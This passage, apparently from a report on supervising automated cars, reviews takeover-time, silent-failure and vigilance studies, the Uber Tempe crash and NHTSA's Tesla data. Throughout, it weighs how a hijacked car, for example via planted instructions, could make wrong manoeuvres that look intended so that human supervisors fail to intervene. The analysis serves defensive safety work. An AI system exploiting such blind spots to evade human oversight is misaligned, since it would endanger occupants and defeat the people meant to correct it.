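$$P(T > 3.3) \approx 0.42, \qquad P(T > 6) \approx 0.05, \qquad P(T > 8) \approx 0.01$$

If the time budget equaled the mean takeover time, 42 in 100 drivers would not have touched the controls before it ran out. With a budget of 6 seconds, one in 20 would still be too late. The slowest drivers on real roads could be faster than this, since people hurry when they see a hazard approaching, or slower, since the volunteers in experiments are usually awake and sober. Zhang and colleagues point out that crash risk depends on outliers, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and they decline to recommend a safe time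 budget based on their averages.

The time budget also has to cover whatever the driver does after the first input. Liang and colleagues compared takeover times in ten experiments with the time budgets the experimenters recommended. Drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended budgets allowed another 6.00 seconds. Recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the experimenters disagreed about what counts as a good outcome. Many studies use 7 seconds, but one of the first to test that figure found that drivers had poor situation awareness. Liang and colleagues would prefer a budget that adapts to the driver and the situation.

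### Control and attention return more slowly

By the usual definition, a driver has taken over once they have turned the wheel by 2 degrees, but they may not yet be driving well. In *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Favarò, Eurich and colleagues (2019) tested this with 40 people in a simulator. The automation switched off on an S-shaped bend, with a sound and an icon but no advance warning, and the drivers had to stay in their lane. They unintentionally left it in 69% of cases, yet all but one described the takeover as successful.

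The cars' maximum drift from the centre of the lane rose from an average of 0.9 metres at 55 mph (about 89 km/h) to 2 metres at 65 mph (about 105 km/h). Half the drivers said they never saw the icon. Most responded first by steering and accelerating, and about a third of those later remembered braking. If drivers can be this wrong about their own takeovers, their confidence does not reliably predict how well they would do in an emergency.

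*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) measured how long drivers take to settle after taking control. The study covered 704 takeovers by 58 drivers, who had been playing a puzzle game on a phone while a simulated car drove through a town. The researchers divided the seconds after each takeover into short windows and counted a measurement as stable once it no longer differed from those in later windows. Steering settled about 8 seconds after the takeover and speed after 8 to 10. Heart rate took more than 10 seconds, and skin conductance, a measure of arousal, hadn't settled when the analysis ended. These times exclude the driver's reaction to the alert. With a typical reaction time added, steady driving returns roughly 11 to 13 seconds after the request.

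Other methods give longer times. Gruden and colleagues describe three experiments in which drivers said "stable" when they felt fully in control, which took 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds on average. In another study, for over five minutes after taking over, about a quarter of drivers spent more than 10 seconds of each minute outside their lane. Recovery time evidently depends on the situation and on how researchers define recovery.

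Attention to the road also takes time to return. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten studied this on public roads around Gothenburg, with 30 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Someone in the back seat drove the car with hidden controls, while the participant in front believed it was driving itself. The participants could use a phone or read. Four times during the drive, the car sounded a tone and displayed a message behind the steering wheel. The participant then had 6 seconds to switch off the automation by pressing two buttons.

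These people looked at the road about 75% of the time when they drove manually and 41% of the time with the automation on. One second after the request, the share was 8%, because the alert drew their eyes to the message on the display. The share took 15 seconds to return to the level of manual driving. Experience didn't help during the hour-long test, since people looked at the road no more during their fourth takeover than during their first.

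The display partly caused the drop to 8%, and projecting the message onto the windscreen might make the drop smaller. But Pipkorn and colleagues note that a driver could still look at the message instead of the road behind it. Their participants may also have felt safer than real owners would, because they knew that someone in the back could intervene.

In Gruden and colleagues' simulator, the share of time that drivers spent looking away from the road settled about 2 seconds after the takeover. This is compatible with Pipkorn and colleagues' result, because Gruden's team checked whether drivers' gaze had stopped changing, while Pipkorn's team checked whether it matched the same people's manual driving. Gruden's simulator also projected its alerts onto the road ahead. Pipkorn's measure is more relevant to safety, because drivers' gaze can settle while they are still looking at the road too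 little. Looking at the road is only the start of situation awareness, so 15 seconds is better read as a minimum for full recovery than as an estimate of it.

### How much time cars give

UN Regulation 157 sets international rules for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. Bazilinskyy and colleagues explain that drivers may use such a system only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h for cars that can change lanes while bringing themselves to a safe stop.

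The car makes that safe stop if the driver ignores a takeover request. Under the regulation, it must keep driving for at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins the stop, unless it has a severe fault. Ten seconds is ample time for a first input, since only about 2 drivers in 1,000 would need longer in the lognormal example above. It leaves less margin for recovering steady control and is too short for normal attention to return.

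Under the regulation, the car stops itself if nobody responds, so the driver is not the last safeguard in this situation. The protection is weaker when a driver responds too soon, because someone who takes the wheel after 3 seconds ends the automation's help and may then drive for another 12 seconds while paying less attention to the road than normal.

A Level 2 car does not have to give the driver 10 seconds to take over, because the driver is supposed to be watching already. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much warning two such cars gave on a closed track in China when driven into bends at up to 120 km/h and towards stationary obstacles. Neither car issued a takeover request in any test. When a car was about to leave its lane in a bend, it sometimes gave a lane-departure warning, but only 0.42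 to 0.79 seconds before it crossed the line. The lane-keeping function switched itself off as the warning came, so the driver also lost the car's help.

Even the Californian test drivers, who took 1.14 seconds on average, would mostly have been too late. The cars did better with obstacles they recognised. One warned the driver an average of 3.79 seconds before a collision, and the other 2.95 seconds. That leaves an average driver a second or less after the first input, and the slowest drivers no time. Neither car gave any warning for an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box.

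Li and colleagues conclude that a driver needs at least 4.12 seconds to deal with an obstacle ahead and 1.87 seconds to correct a drift out of the lane. The first figure adds the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds to the 1.40 seconds that their experienced test drivers had left when they intervened. The second figure is less convincing because it doesn't allow for an ordinary driver's reaction time. It adds the same 1.40 seconds to 0.47 seconds, which is how long before leaving its lane one of the cars gave a warning.

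A fatal crash in March 2025 showed that a driver can react quickly and still be too late. A Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h at night on an expressway in Anhui, China, with its Level 2 system engaged, when it reached a lane closed for roadworks. According to data Xiaomi released, the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow down, and the driver took over about a second later. The car hit a concrete barrier between two and four seconds after the warning, and three people died. The driver took over in well under half the average time in the experiments, but then had too little time to steer or stop.

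All these times are a best case for a hijack, because a hijacked car would probably not warn the driver. The driver would have to notice the problem unaided, after the car had already started doing the wrong thing. Regulation 157 guarantees drivers time to respond before the car starts to stop, but in a hijack they would have only the time the attack happened to leave. One of the drivers in Gothenburg looked away from the road for about five minutes while the automation was on, as a Level 3 driver is allowed to. A hijacked car travelling at 70 km/h could cover almost 6 kilometres in that time.

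## How drivers respond when the car goes wrong without warning

Silent failures are the closest driving evidence to a hijack, but researchers have studied them much less than takeover requests. In a simulator at the University of Leeds, one team measured how fast people respond to a steering error when they are watching for it. On a test track near Gothenburg, another team gave drivers half an hour of almost perfect automation and then put an obstacle in their way. The results look very different, mainly because the Leeds drivers expected something to go wrong.

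### When the steering drifts

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) tested 20 staff and students. Each did 192 trials of 15 seconds, in which a simulated car steered itself into a bend at about 29 km/h. A few seconds in, the researchers added a constant error to the car's rate of turn, so that it began to drift towards one edge of the road. A real car might do this if it stopped detecting the lane boundary and followed some other marking. Participants kept their hands loosely on the moving wheel and had to keep the car on the road, pulling a paddle behind the wheel to take control. The largest errors would have taken the car off the road in 2.2 seconds, and the smallest in almost 20.

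The main measure was time to lane crossing, which is how long the car would take to leave its lane if nobody intervened. This is a better measure of safety than reaction time, because a two-second response is fast enough if the car would take ten seconds to leave the lane but too late if it would take two.

Let $F$ be the time to lane crossing when the failure begins, and $M$ the margin, meaning the time still left when the driver takes control. The response time is the difference between them. For drivers with no other task, the average results in seconds were

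$$M \approx 0.33 + 0.36F, \qquad \text{response time} = F - M \approx 0.64F - 0.33$$

When a failure would take the car out of its lane in 2 seconds, the average driver responds after 0.95 seconds and has 1.05 seconds left. When it would take 6 seconds, the driver responds after 3.51 seconds and has 2.49 left. Drivers therefore respond about 0.64 seconds later for each extra second a gentler failure allows, but still have more time left when they do. The formula only holds for failures like those in the experiment, since it would give a response time of almost zero for a failure that takes the car out of its lane in half a second.

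Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers add up the error they see over time, so they respond to a small error only after watching it for a while. Each driver's responses also varied a good deal from trial to trial. This variation accounted for about 61% of the spread in the model's predictions, compared with 35% for differences between drivers, so one quick response doesn't reliably predict another.

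In some trials, participants also had to listen for target letters in a stream of spoken ones. This cut the average margin by about 0.1 seconds. It also made their first steering correction about 12% smaller than an undistracted driver would have made with the same margin.

Everyone who took over did so while the car was still in its lane, and the car left the road afterwards in only nine trials (0.25%). In about one trial in seven, the 15 seconds ran out before the driver took control, which could happen when the drift was gentle.

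### Why the same results predict crashes on real roads

The participants had good reason to be ready. Each trial contained a drift, even if a negligible one, so they knew an error would come within seconds. There was no traffic and little to look at except the road. By contrast, an owner may drive for months without seeing the car make a comparable mistake.

Ordinary bends also leave little time. Suppose the car stops turning partway round a bend and carries straight on from the middle of its lane. With a bend of radius $R$, a lane of width $W$ and a speed of $v$, the centre of the car reaches the edge of the lane after roughly

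$$F \approx \frac{\sqrt{RW}}{v}$$

Mole and colleagues give two examples based on British design standards, both with lanes 3.65 metres wide. On a rural bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car at 60 mph (97 km/h) leaves its lane in 1.6 seconds. On a motorway bend with a radius of 2,000 metres, a car at 70 mph (113 km/h) takes 2.7 seconds. According to the fitted formula, the average driver would take control with 0.91 seconds left on the rural road and 1.30 seconds left on the motorway.

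A driver who takes over at the last instant still leaves the lane, because the car needs time to turn back. The researchers therefore counted a margin below half a second as too late. Allowing for variation between and within drivers, they predicted that 1.3% of failures with an $F$ of 2 seconds would end outside the lane, or 4.4% if the driver was also doing the listening task.

Those predictions are for drivers who expect a failure. In Zhang and colleagues' review, people needed an extra second for their first takeover. With that delay, the average motorway driver would have 0.30 seconds left, which is too little, and the average driver on the rural road would respond only after the car had left its lane. The model then predicts that more than 75% of failures on these two bends would end in a lane exit. The extra second comes from experiments with alerts, so the 75% is better treated as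 an illustration of how little time drivers have to spare than as a forecast. Mole and colleagues consider even their original predictions a best case, although they acknowledge that a simulator without motion or engine noise may have slowed people down.

Other experiments also warn drivers to expect failures. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people supervised a simulated car that overtook slower traffic and, in every automated trial, steered towards a motorcyclist it had failed to detect. The researchers had told participants that the system might detect objects wrongly and that they would need to intervene. This is a reasonable way to study how people correct a car, which was the purpose, but it can't show whether an unsuspecting driver would realise that the car needed correcting.

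### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) let drivers get used to a car that worked. They ran three test-track experiments with 106 people, and the crash results below come from the 76 in two of them. Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo that appeared to drive itself, following another car at up to 70 km/h for 30 minutes. A safety driver sat in the back seat.

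The researchers did a lot to keep the drivers engaged. They told every driver to supervise the car continuously and to steer or brake whenever necessary, and gave examples of things the car could not handle, including objects in the lane. Sixty of the 76 drivers had classroom training. Anyone who looked away for too long or too often got a reminder.

After half an hour, the car ahead swerved out of the lane, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable car. The participants could have seen the object earlier from the top of a rise, 206 metres and about 11 seconds away, before the car ahead hid it. When it reappeared, they had about 3 seconds left. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers hit the object.

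In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the video and found that all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of those who crashed, none braked, about half never steered, and about a third never put a hand on the wheel.

They did not understand that they had to act. Of those who crashed, 95% said they had expected the car to deal with the object, even though the researchers had told them it might not. Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the hazard but wrongly predicts what the automation will do about it. A driver who expects the car to brake has no reason to intervene yet, and may wait until it's too late.

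An object in the car's path looks larger as it gets closer. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that someone driving manually reacts when it grows faster than it should, while someone who expects the car to brake tolerates more growth before becoming alarmed. They cite an earlier study in which adaptive cruise control, which normally keeps its distance from the car ahead, failed without warning as that car braked. Its users braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, who had never expected the car to brake for them. The explanation fits the test-track results, but that experiment wasn't designed to test it.

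| Group of drivers | Number who crashed |
|---|---|
| High trust that the car would handle the object | 21 of 46 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 0 of 4 |
| Low trust | 0 of 26 |
| Required to keep hands on the wheel | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Not required to | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Object was an inflatable car | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| Object was a garbage bag | 13 of 46 (28%) |

Trust made by far the largest difference. High-trust and low-trust drivers first showed surprise at about the same point, 7 to 8 seconds before reaching the object. But the typical low-trust driver began to steer 1.91 seconds before reaching it, and the typical high-trust driver only 1.10 seconds before. So the high-trust drivers seem to have noticed just as early that something was wrong, but waited longer to act.

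The researchers asked drivers about trust only after the event, so crashing may have influenced their answers. The low-trust group was also small, and no crashes among 26 people is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 11%. But the difference between 0% and 46% is too large to be due to chance.

Drivers required to keep their hands on the wheel did so in 28 of 30 cases, but they steered no earlier than the others. Although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, nearly a third of the drivers under the rule crashed, so it doesn't guarantee safety. Pipkorn and colleagues think holding the wheel might help more when a car suddenly steers the wrong way, because a driver may resist the movement by reflex. That would matter for some hijacks, though probably not for a gentle change of course.

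These drivers were watching the object at the end, but they had not necessarily been attentive all along. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) analysed how 54 of the participants behaved over the whole drive. Those who later crashed tended to look at the road less, stare at its centre, or respond slowly to reminders.

Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested 96 people in a modified Infiniti for the US road-safety regulator. The researchers trained some participants to expect more of the steering system than others. Midway through a test-track session, often while the participant was texting or watching a video, the car either began to leave its lane or came upon a slow vehicle that had been hidden from view. The training did not affect response times. Several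 people who encountered the slow vehicle never braked and relied on the adaptive cruise control to slow the car. After this event, participants kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel more, but their reported trust did not change significantly.

Li and colleagues describe a similar crash on a public road in December 2022. A car with Level 2 assistance switched on reached roadworks on a straight, well-lit urban expressway at 11 p.m. Nothing blocked the view of the cones, the signs or the works vehicle, which had its tail lights on. The car gave no warning, braked and steered only at the last moment, and hit the works vehicle. Li and colleagues blame over-reliance on the automation, which is plausible, but their account doesn't establish where the driver was looking.

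### What a warning changes

In a companion experiment, the car did warn the driver. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) compares Victor's drivers with a group who rode on a test track in a car they did not have to supervise. That car issued a takeover request shortly before a hazard came into view. Every driver in this group took control, and nobody hit anything. They handled the hazard about as well as they did after driving manually, whether the automation had been on for a short or a longer time.

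More than a quarter of the unwarned drivers crashed and none of the warned ones did, but the warning wasn't the only difference. The takeover request came before the hazard was visible, so the warned drivers were already in control when they saw it. Their car was also fully responsible for the driving until it issued the request, while Victor's drivers were supposed to be responsible throughout. A warning with three seconds to go might have prevented fewer of the crashes. Still, the comparison fits expectation mismatch well, because a takeover request explicitly tells the driver that the car won't handle what comes next.

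### Malfunctions copied from real cars

In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023), Paula, Bauder and colleagues wanted figures that courts could use to decide whether a driver should have been able to prevent a crash. They drove a Volkswagen and a Tesla along a winding country road with the automation on and recorded how the cars drifted across the centre line in tight bends. Then they reproduced this drift in a moving simulator with 32 drivers.

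The simulated car drove almost 9 kilometres without a mistake. It then entered a bend too tight for the steering force the system could apply, and crossed into the path of an oncoming car. All 31 drivers who had the automation on ended up in the wrong lane. Twenty-nine of them had their hands off the wheel at that moment, which the system allowed for up to 15 seconds at a time. A warning appeared about a third of a second after the car crossed the line, but by then the drivers had seen that they needed to act.

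The drivers took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to steer after the car began to cross into the wrong lane. Moving their hands to the wheel took 0.44 seconds of that on average. Experts usually assume 0.6 to 1.2 seconds for a surprised driver who is steering manually. The cars spent an average of 1.91 seconds in the wrong lane, and the oncoming car was 2.75 seconds away when they entered that lane.

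All 31 drivers left their lane partly because the study was designed so that the car gave them nothing to react to until it reached the line. They then responded quickly and correctly, since a car in the wrong lane with traffic approaching is unmistakably wrong. The 0.44 seconds also helps explain Victor's result. Having hands on the wheel saves time once a driver has decided to steer, but many of Victor's drivers never made that decision.

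The same people did much worse with a second malfunction. The simulated car mistook a turning vehicle in the next lane for an obstacle in its own and braked hard, with a truck close behind. The car also sounded a tone and displayed a collision warning. The driver could override the braking only by pressing the accelerator, and 25 of the 32 failed to do so before the car stopped. Of those 25, nine never moved their right foot, nine rested it on the accelerator without pressing, and seven pressed the brake. Half of the participants had read an information sheet, based on the manufacturers' manuals, that explained how to override the braking, but they did no better than the rest.

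The car did give a warning, so this was not strictly a silent failure, but the warning was false and made the braking look justified. Pressing the accelerator during a collision warning also goes against what drivers have learned, and the hesitation of those who had a foot on the pedal suggests they weren't sure the car was wrong. They had a few seconds to decide whether it had detected something they had missed.

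### Experiments from 2026

*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating Victor's experiment with current technology. Its 45 participants made the same simulated city commute five times over roughly two weeks. The car tracked their gaze and warned them when they looked away for too long, as current UN rules and European safety ratings require. Near the end of the last drive, a construction barrier blocked the lane. The car did not respond to the barrier or to a 10 km/h sign 50 metres before it, and still displayed the automation as active.

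For 22 of the drivers, the car had never shown a weakness before. Eight of them got within 1.5 seconds of the barrier, including two who hit it. The other 23 had met several situations in every drive that the car couldn't handle, and each time it had issued a takeover request. These drivers responded sooner, and four got within 1.5 seconds of the barrier, including one who crashed.

In all, 3 of the 45 drivers crashed (7%), compared with 28% in Victor's study. The gaze monitoring may have helped, but the task was also easier. At the 30 km/h speed limit, drivers had almost 6 seconds from the sign to the barrier, while drivers in Victor's study had about 3 seconds after the object reappeared. Nkusi and colleagues suspect that some participants expected something unusual in their final session. The researchers find even three crashes worrying because an attentive driver should have managed this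 event comfortably.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, gave 48 drivers six silent failures each in a simulated city, after one practice failure. The car failed to react to hazards such as roadworks or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Each hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for at least 8 seconds. The drivers did not take over in 14.5% of the events, even though they knew by then what a silent failure was. They did worse at night and when something hid the hazard at first.

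### When the wrong behaviour looks intended

None of these experiments involved an attacker, and in most of them the car did something no sensible driver would do on purpose. A hijacked car might instead take an exit, change lanes or slow down, which it also does when it is working properly.

The drivers in Mole's study could judge the car against the edges of the road. But if planted instructions send a car down the wrong exit, it may stay centred in its lane, and then the visual error that seems to prompt drivers to act never builds up. To catch the change, the driver has to remember the intended route and think to compare the car's course with it at the right moment.

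Victor's results suggest that many drivers would then assume the car was right. More than a quarter of the drivers waited for the car to deal with a garbage bag in its path, even though there is no good reason to drive into one. When a car slows or changes lanes, the driver can easily think of a good reason, such as a hazard that only the sensors have detected. Paula's false braking alarm is the nearest test of this, and most drivers let the car carry on. In Wang's experiment, some participants could see the car's planned path drawn on the road ahead, and during failures it ran straight into the hazard. This display raised their trust in the car but had no significant overall effect on whether they took over.

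If looking at the object counts as noticing it in the formula for preventing harm, nearly all of Victor's drivers noticed it. The chance that a driver then recognised the problem and avoided the crash was 55 in 76, or 0.72. Among drivers with high trust, it was 25 in 46, or 0.54. None of these experiments measured that chance for a manoeuvre that looks intended. It would probably be lower, because the driver would have less evidence that anything is wrong.

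A slow response doesn't always lead to a crash. A driver who takes several minutes to realise that the car left at the wrong exit loses some time but can turn round, unless the attacker has something worse planned further along. Drivers would recognise a violent swerve at once, but a surprised driver may have too little time to correct even a car that simply stops turning on an ordinary bend. Human supervision is least useful against manoeuvres between these two cases, which look routine for the first two or three seconds and look wrong only when the driver can no longer prevent the crash. One example is the car drifting towards the wrong branch of a motorway, if there is a barrier where the road divides.

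## How attention and situation awareness fade during supervision

Many of the drivers in the silent-failure experiments were looking at the road when the car went wrong, but on a long trip with a reliable car, the supervisor may have stopped watching well before then. Psychologists have studied this loss of attention since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth tested radar operators and found that they missed more signals as a watch went on. According to *Underload on the Road* (2021), a review of research on partly automated driving, most of this decline, known as the vigilance decrement, comes in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off.

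### Why watching is hard

One explanation is underload, or having too little to do. *Underload on the Road* cites an analysis of an automated car whose driver had to act only once every 150 to 250 miles, or roughly every two and a half to four hours at 60 mph. With so little to respond to, people become less alert and their minds wander, even if their eyes stay on the road. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, people on their usual sleep schedules felt sleepier, reacted more slowly and slipped into sleep more often when they supervised an automated car than when they drove.

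Other psychologists think watching is hard work because staying alert for a rare signal uses up a limited supply of attention. If they are right, giving a supervisor more to watch should make the decline worse, whereas it might help if the cause is underload. Both explanations can be true, since forcing oneself to attend to something dull takes effort. But *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, a study of drivers' brain responses, reports reduced attention even in short drives, which fits underload better because exhaustion takes time to develop.

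A supervisor may also learn to trust a system that rarely fails, as in Koopman's stop-sign example, and so check it less. Psychologists call this automation complacency and have found it in air traffic control and simulated industrial plants. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed research on it in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. A break might restore a supervisor who is tired or bored, but it wouldn't undo the trust they built up over months of watching the system drive without fault.

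### Forty minutes of looking for hazards

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), a 40-minute simulator study by Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, the drivers' only task was to watch for hazards. *Underload on the Road* lists 22 drivers and 15 hazards, or about one every three minutes. According to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?*, the drivers detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning. They also responded more slowly as the drive went on.

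The 30% is a relative drop, so a driver who caught 90 hazards in 100 at the start would catch 63 at the end. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a supervisor noticed 80% of hijacks and prevented 42% of them. If the supervisor's rate of noticing hijacks also dropped by 30%, they would prevent only 29%.

The same researchers then tested 60 Texas Tech students. They told KTTZ, a Texas radio station, that one aim was to find out whether complacency or overload caused the decline. The students had to distinguish cars stopped safely at junctions from cars sticking out into their lane. The researchers varied how many cars the students had to judge and how predictable a hazard's location was. Rice University, where DeLucia works, reports that accuracy was at best about 88% in the first ten minutes and fell by 7% to 21% over the 40 minutes.

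Performance was worse when there was more to monitor. This is some evidence against underload, but it is inconclusive because a harder test lowers scores under any theory. DeLucia still thought complacency was a possible cause. The 88% is discouraging in its own right, because these drivers were fresh and knew exactly what kind of hazard to look for, whereas a driver whose car has been hijacked would not know this.

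A fall in detections can mean that drivers have become worse at telling a hazard from a harmless car, or that they have become more reluctant to call anything a hazard. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let $H$ be the share of real hazards that a driver reports and $F$ the share of harmless events that the driver wrongly reports. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

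where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher $d'$ means a better ability to tell hazards from harmless events, and a higher $c$ means more reluctance to report. Suppose $H$ falls from 90% to 63%. If $F$ stays at 10%, $d'$ drops from 2.56 to 1.61, so the driver's ability has declined. If $F$ falls from 10% to 1.3% at the same time, $d'$ doesn't change at all, and the driver only wants more evidence before reporting anything.

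Researchers disagree about whether supervisors become less able to detect problems or more reluctant to respond to them. *Auditory Vigilance Decrement in Drivers of a Partially Automated Vehicle* (Brooks, 2024) cites a 2021 analysis by McCarley and Yamani that found little evidence of lost ability after separating it from reluctance and lapses of attention. But in a driving experiment by Greenlee's group, people supervising a Level 2 car gave more false alarms over time and became worse at telling hazards from harmless events. Either change would help an attacker, but reluctance may help more when the hijack looks plausible, because the supervisor would have to act on weak evidence.

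### Comparisons with ordinary driving

People also tire when they drive manually, so a decline counts against automation only if it is steeper than in manual driving. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-minute experiment by Greenlee's group that made this comparison. Detection did not differ significantly overall between Level 2 and manual driving, but it fell more steeply at Level 2. That could happen if drivers who don't have to steer watch slightly better at first and worse later. If so, a short experiment will make supervision look better than it is on a long trip.

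Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, found a similar pattern on real roads in 2023. Their participants drove a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue, both manually and with the Level 2 system on. The researchers timed responses to a detection task over eight consecutive periods, and performance declined more with the automation on than in manual driving. Responses were slowest in the Volvo, which the researchers attribute to its displays and controls.

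This is good evidence that the simulator results aren't just a product of simulators. It is weaker evidence about how drivers respond to hazards. A detection task measures how much attention a driver has to spare for an artificial signal, and a driver who is slow to answer that signal could still brake for a lorry.

### Experiments that found no decline

Brooks found no decline in vigilance among people who drove manually or those who supervised. Nine students drove a simulator or rode in it with the automation on, and pressed a button whenever they heard a tone above a certain pitch. Those who drove manually were less accurate. Brooks suggests that supervising may leave enough attention for the tones, while driving uses it up.

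There were only four drives of five minutes each, so nobody had to keep watch for long. The tones also kept the participants busy. With nine people in two groups, the experiment would probably have detected only a very large effect, and Brooks presents it as a pilot.

In a larger experiment by Lee and colleagues, 48 drivers met a hazard or a possible hazard about once a minute during four nine-minute drives. They mostly did no worse in later events than in earlier ones. This is roughly what we would expect under any of the explanations, because the drives were too short to exhaust the drivers, something happened often, and the drivers had no reason to trust the car, since they knew it could not detect hazards.

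Studies also disagree about workload. Greenlee's drivers found monitoring demanding, but in several experiments in *Underload on the Road*, people reported less workload after an automated drive than after a manual one. The instructions may explain the difference. Greenlee's participants had to search constantly and report every hazard, while participants in several of the other studies mostly sat through the drive until a single emergency. People driving their own automated cars on a motorway don't have to report hazards, so their situation is probably closer to the second, and boredom and trust probably reduce their attention more than exhaustion does. But none of these experiments followed drivers for the months it takes to build real trust.

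### Measuring what a driver knows

A driver can be awake and facing forwards but still have poor situation awareness, so researchers need a separate way to measure it. Wan and colleagues mention two question-based methods. In the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the simulation, hides the scene and asks, for instance, where the nearest car was and what it was about to do. In the situation present assessment method (SPAM), the experimenter asks questions while the scene keeps running, and times the answers.

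Questions can test all three parts of situation awareness, but they interrupt the drive, and participants who expect them may start to memorise the traffic. Researchers also can't pause the traffic on a real motorway to ask them. Many therefore track eye movements, which gives a continuous record without interruption.

Wan's team combined three eye measurements from the five seconds before a takeover request into one score: pupil size, how long the eyes rested on one point, and how long they took to jump to the next. A model using this score and other information classified takeovers by speed with 82% accuracy. The score is useful for predicting who will respond slowly. It is less convincing as a measure of situation awareness, because it measures eye behavior and is only weak evidence of what people have understood.

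The drivers in that experiment either watched videos and answered questions about them, or read news and sent messages. The type of task affected all three eye measurements but made no significant difference to how fast the drivers took over. Every driver had some task, so the result does not show that such tasks are harmless. Automation also makes distraction more likely, since people use their phones more when the car is driving.

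Lee and colleagues show how misleading gaze can be. Their drivers wore eye-tracking glasses, and in five of the six types of event they looked at the hazard about equally early in both modes. In the sixth, they looked earlier when supervising. Yet they acted later in every event that called for action:

| Hazard | Manual driving | Hands-off Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before the hazard developed | 0.39 s after |
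| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after |
| Oncoming car turning across | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before |

When the pedestrian from the left stepped out, the car was 2 seconds from a collision. The average manual driver had already responded by then, while the average supervisor did not respond until a fifth of that time had passed. Some of this delay may come from the instructions, because participants had to keep the automation on as much as possible and braking switched it off. Manual drivers had no such reason to put off slowing down. But real supervisors also have to decide whether a possible problem justifies taking over.

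### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its own driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. A test operator sat in the driver's seat. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard once it could no longer avoid a collision, and relied on the operator as the backstop. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations that Volvo simulated.

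The NTSB found that the operator had been streaming a television show on a phone for the whole trip and had looked down for nearly a third of it, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes, the operator looked down 23 times, according to Transport Topics. The last glance lasted five seconds and ended about a second before impact. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

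Someone watching the road would have had to brake within 1.9 seconds of coming out of a bend, or within 3.5 seconds of the system first detecting the pedestrian. NTSB concluded that this was probably enough time. That seems reasonable, because the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds falls between those two figures and comes largely from people who were not watching. It still left little time to spare for someone who got no warning from the car.

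The operator seemed qualified for the job, having completed three weeks of training, driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance award. Investigators ruled out fatigue. The show was already streaming when the trip began, so the operator did not start out attentive and then fade. Learned trust explains the inattention better than exhaustion does, though rule-breaking may also explain it.

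Other operators had broken the phone rule. Uber rarely checked the videos from its in-car cameras, yet it caught 18 people using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two operators to one. The NTSB wrote that "humans are very poor at this task" of monitoring automation for failures. It nevertheless named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak precautions as contributing factors. Anyone who thinks that supervisors mainly absorb blame could cite that ordering.

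### Drivers in Tesla crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has looked for the same problem among ordinary owners. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, was allegedly in use. When it closed the inquiry, NHTSA explained that about half were of little use to investigators because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or the crash was unrelated. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 14 people died.

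For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 (17%) |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 (37%) |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 (39%) |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 (7%) |

More than half of the drivers had at least five seconds before the crash, which is ample time to start responding. Among 135 crashes with usable records, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks.

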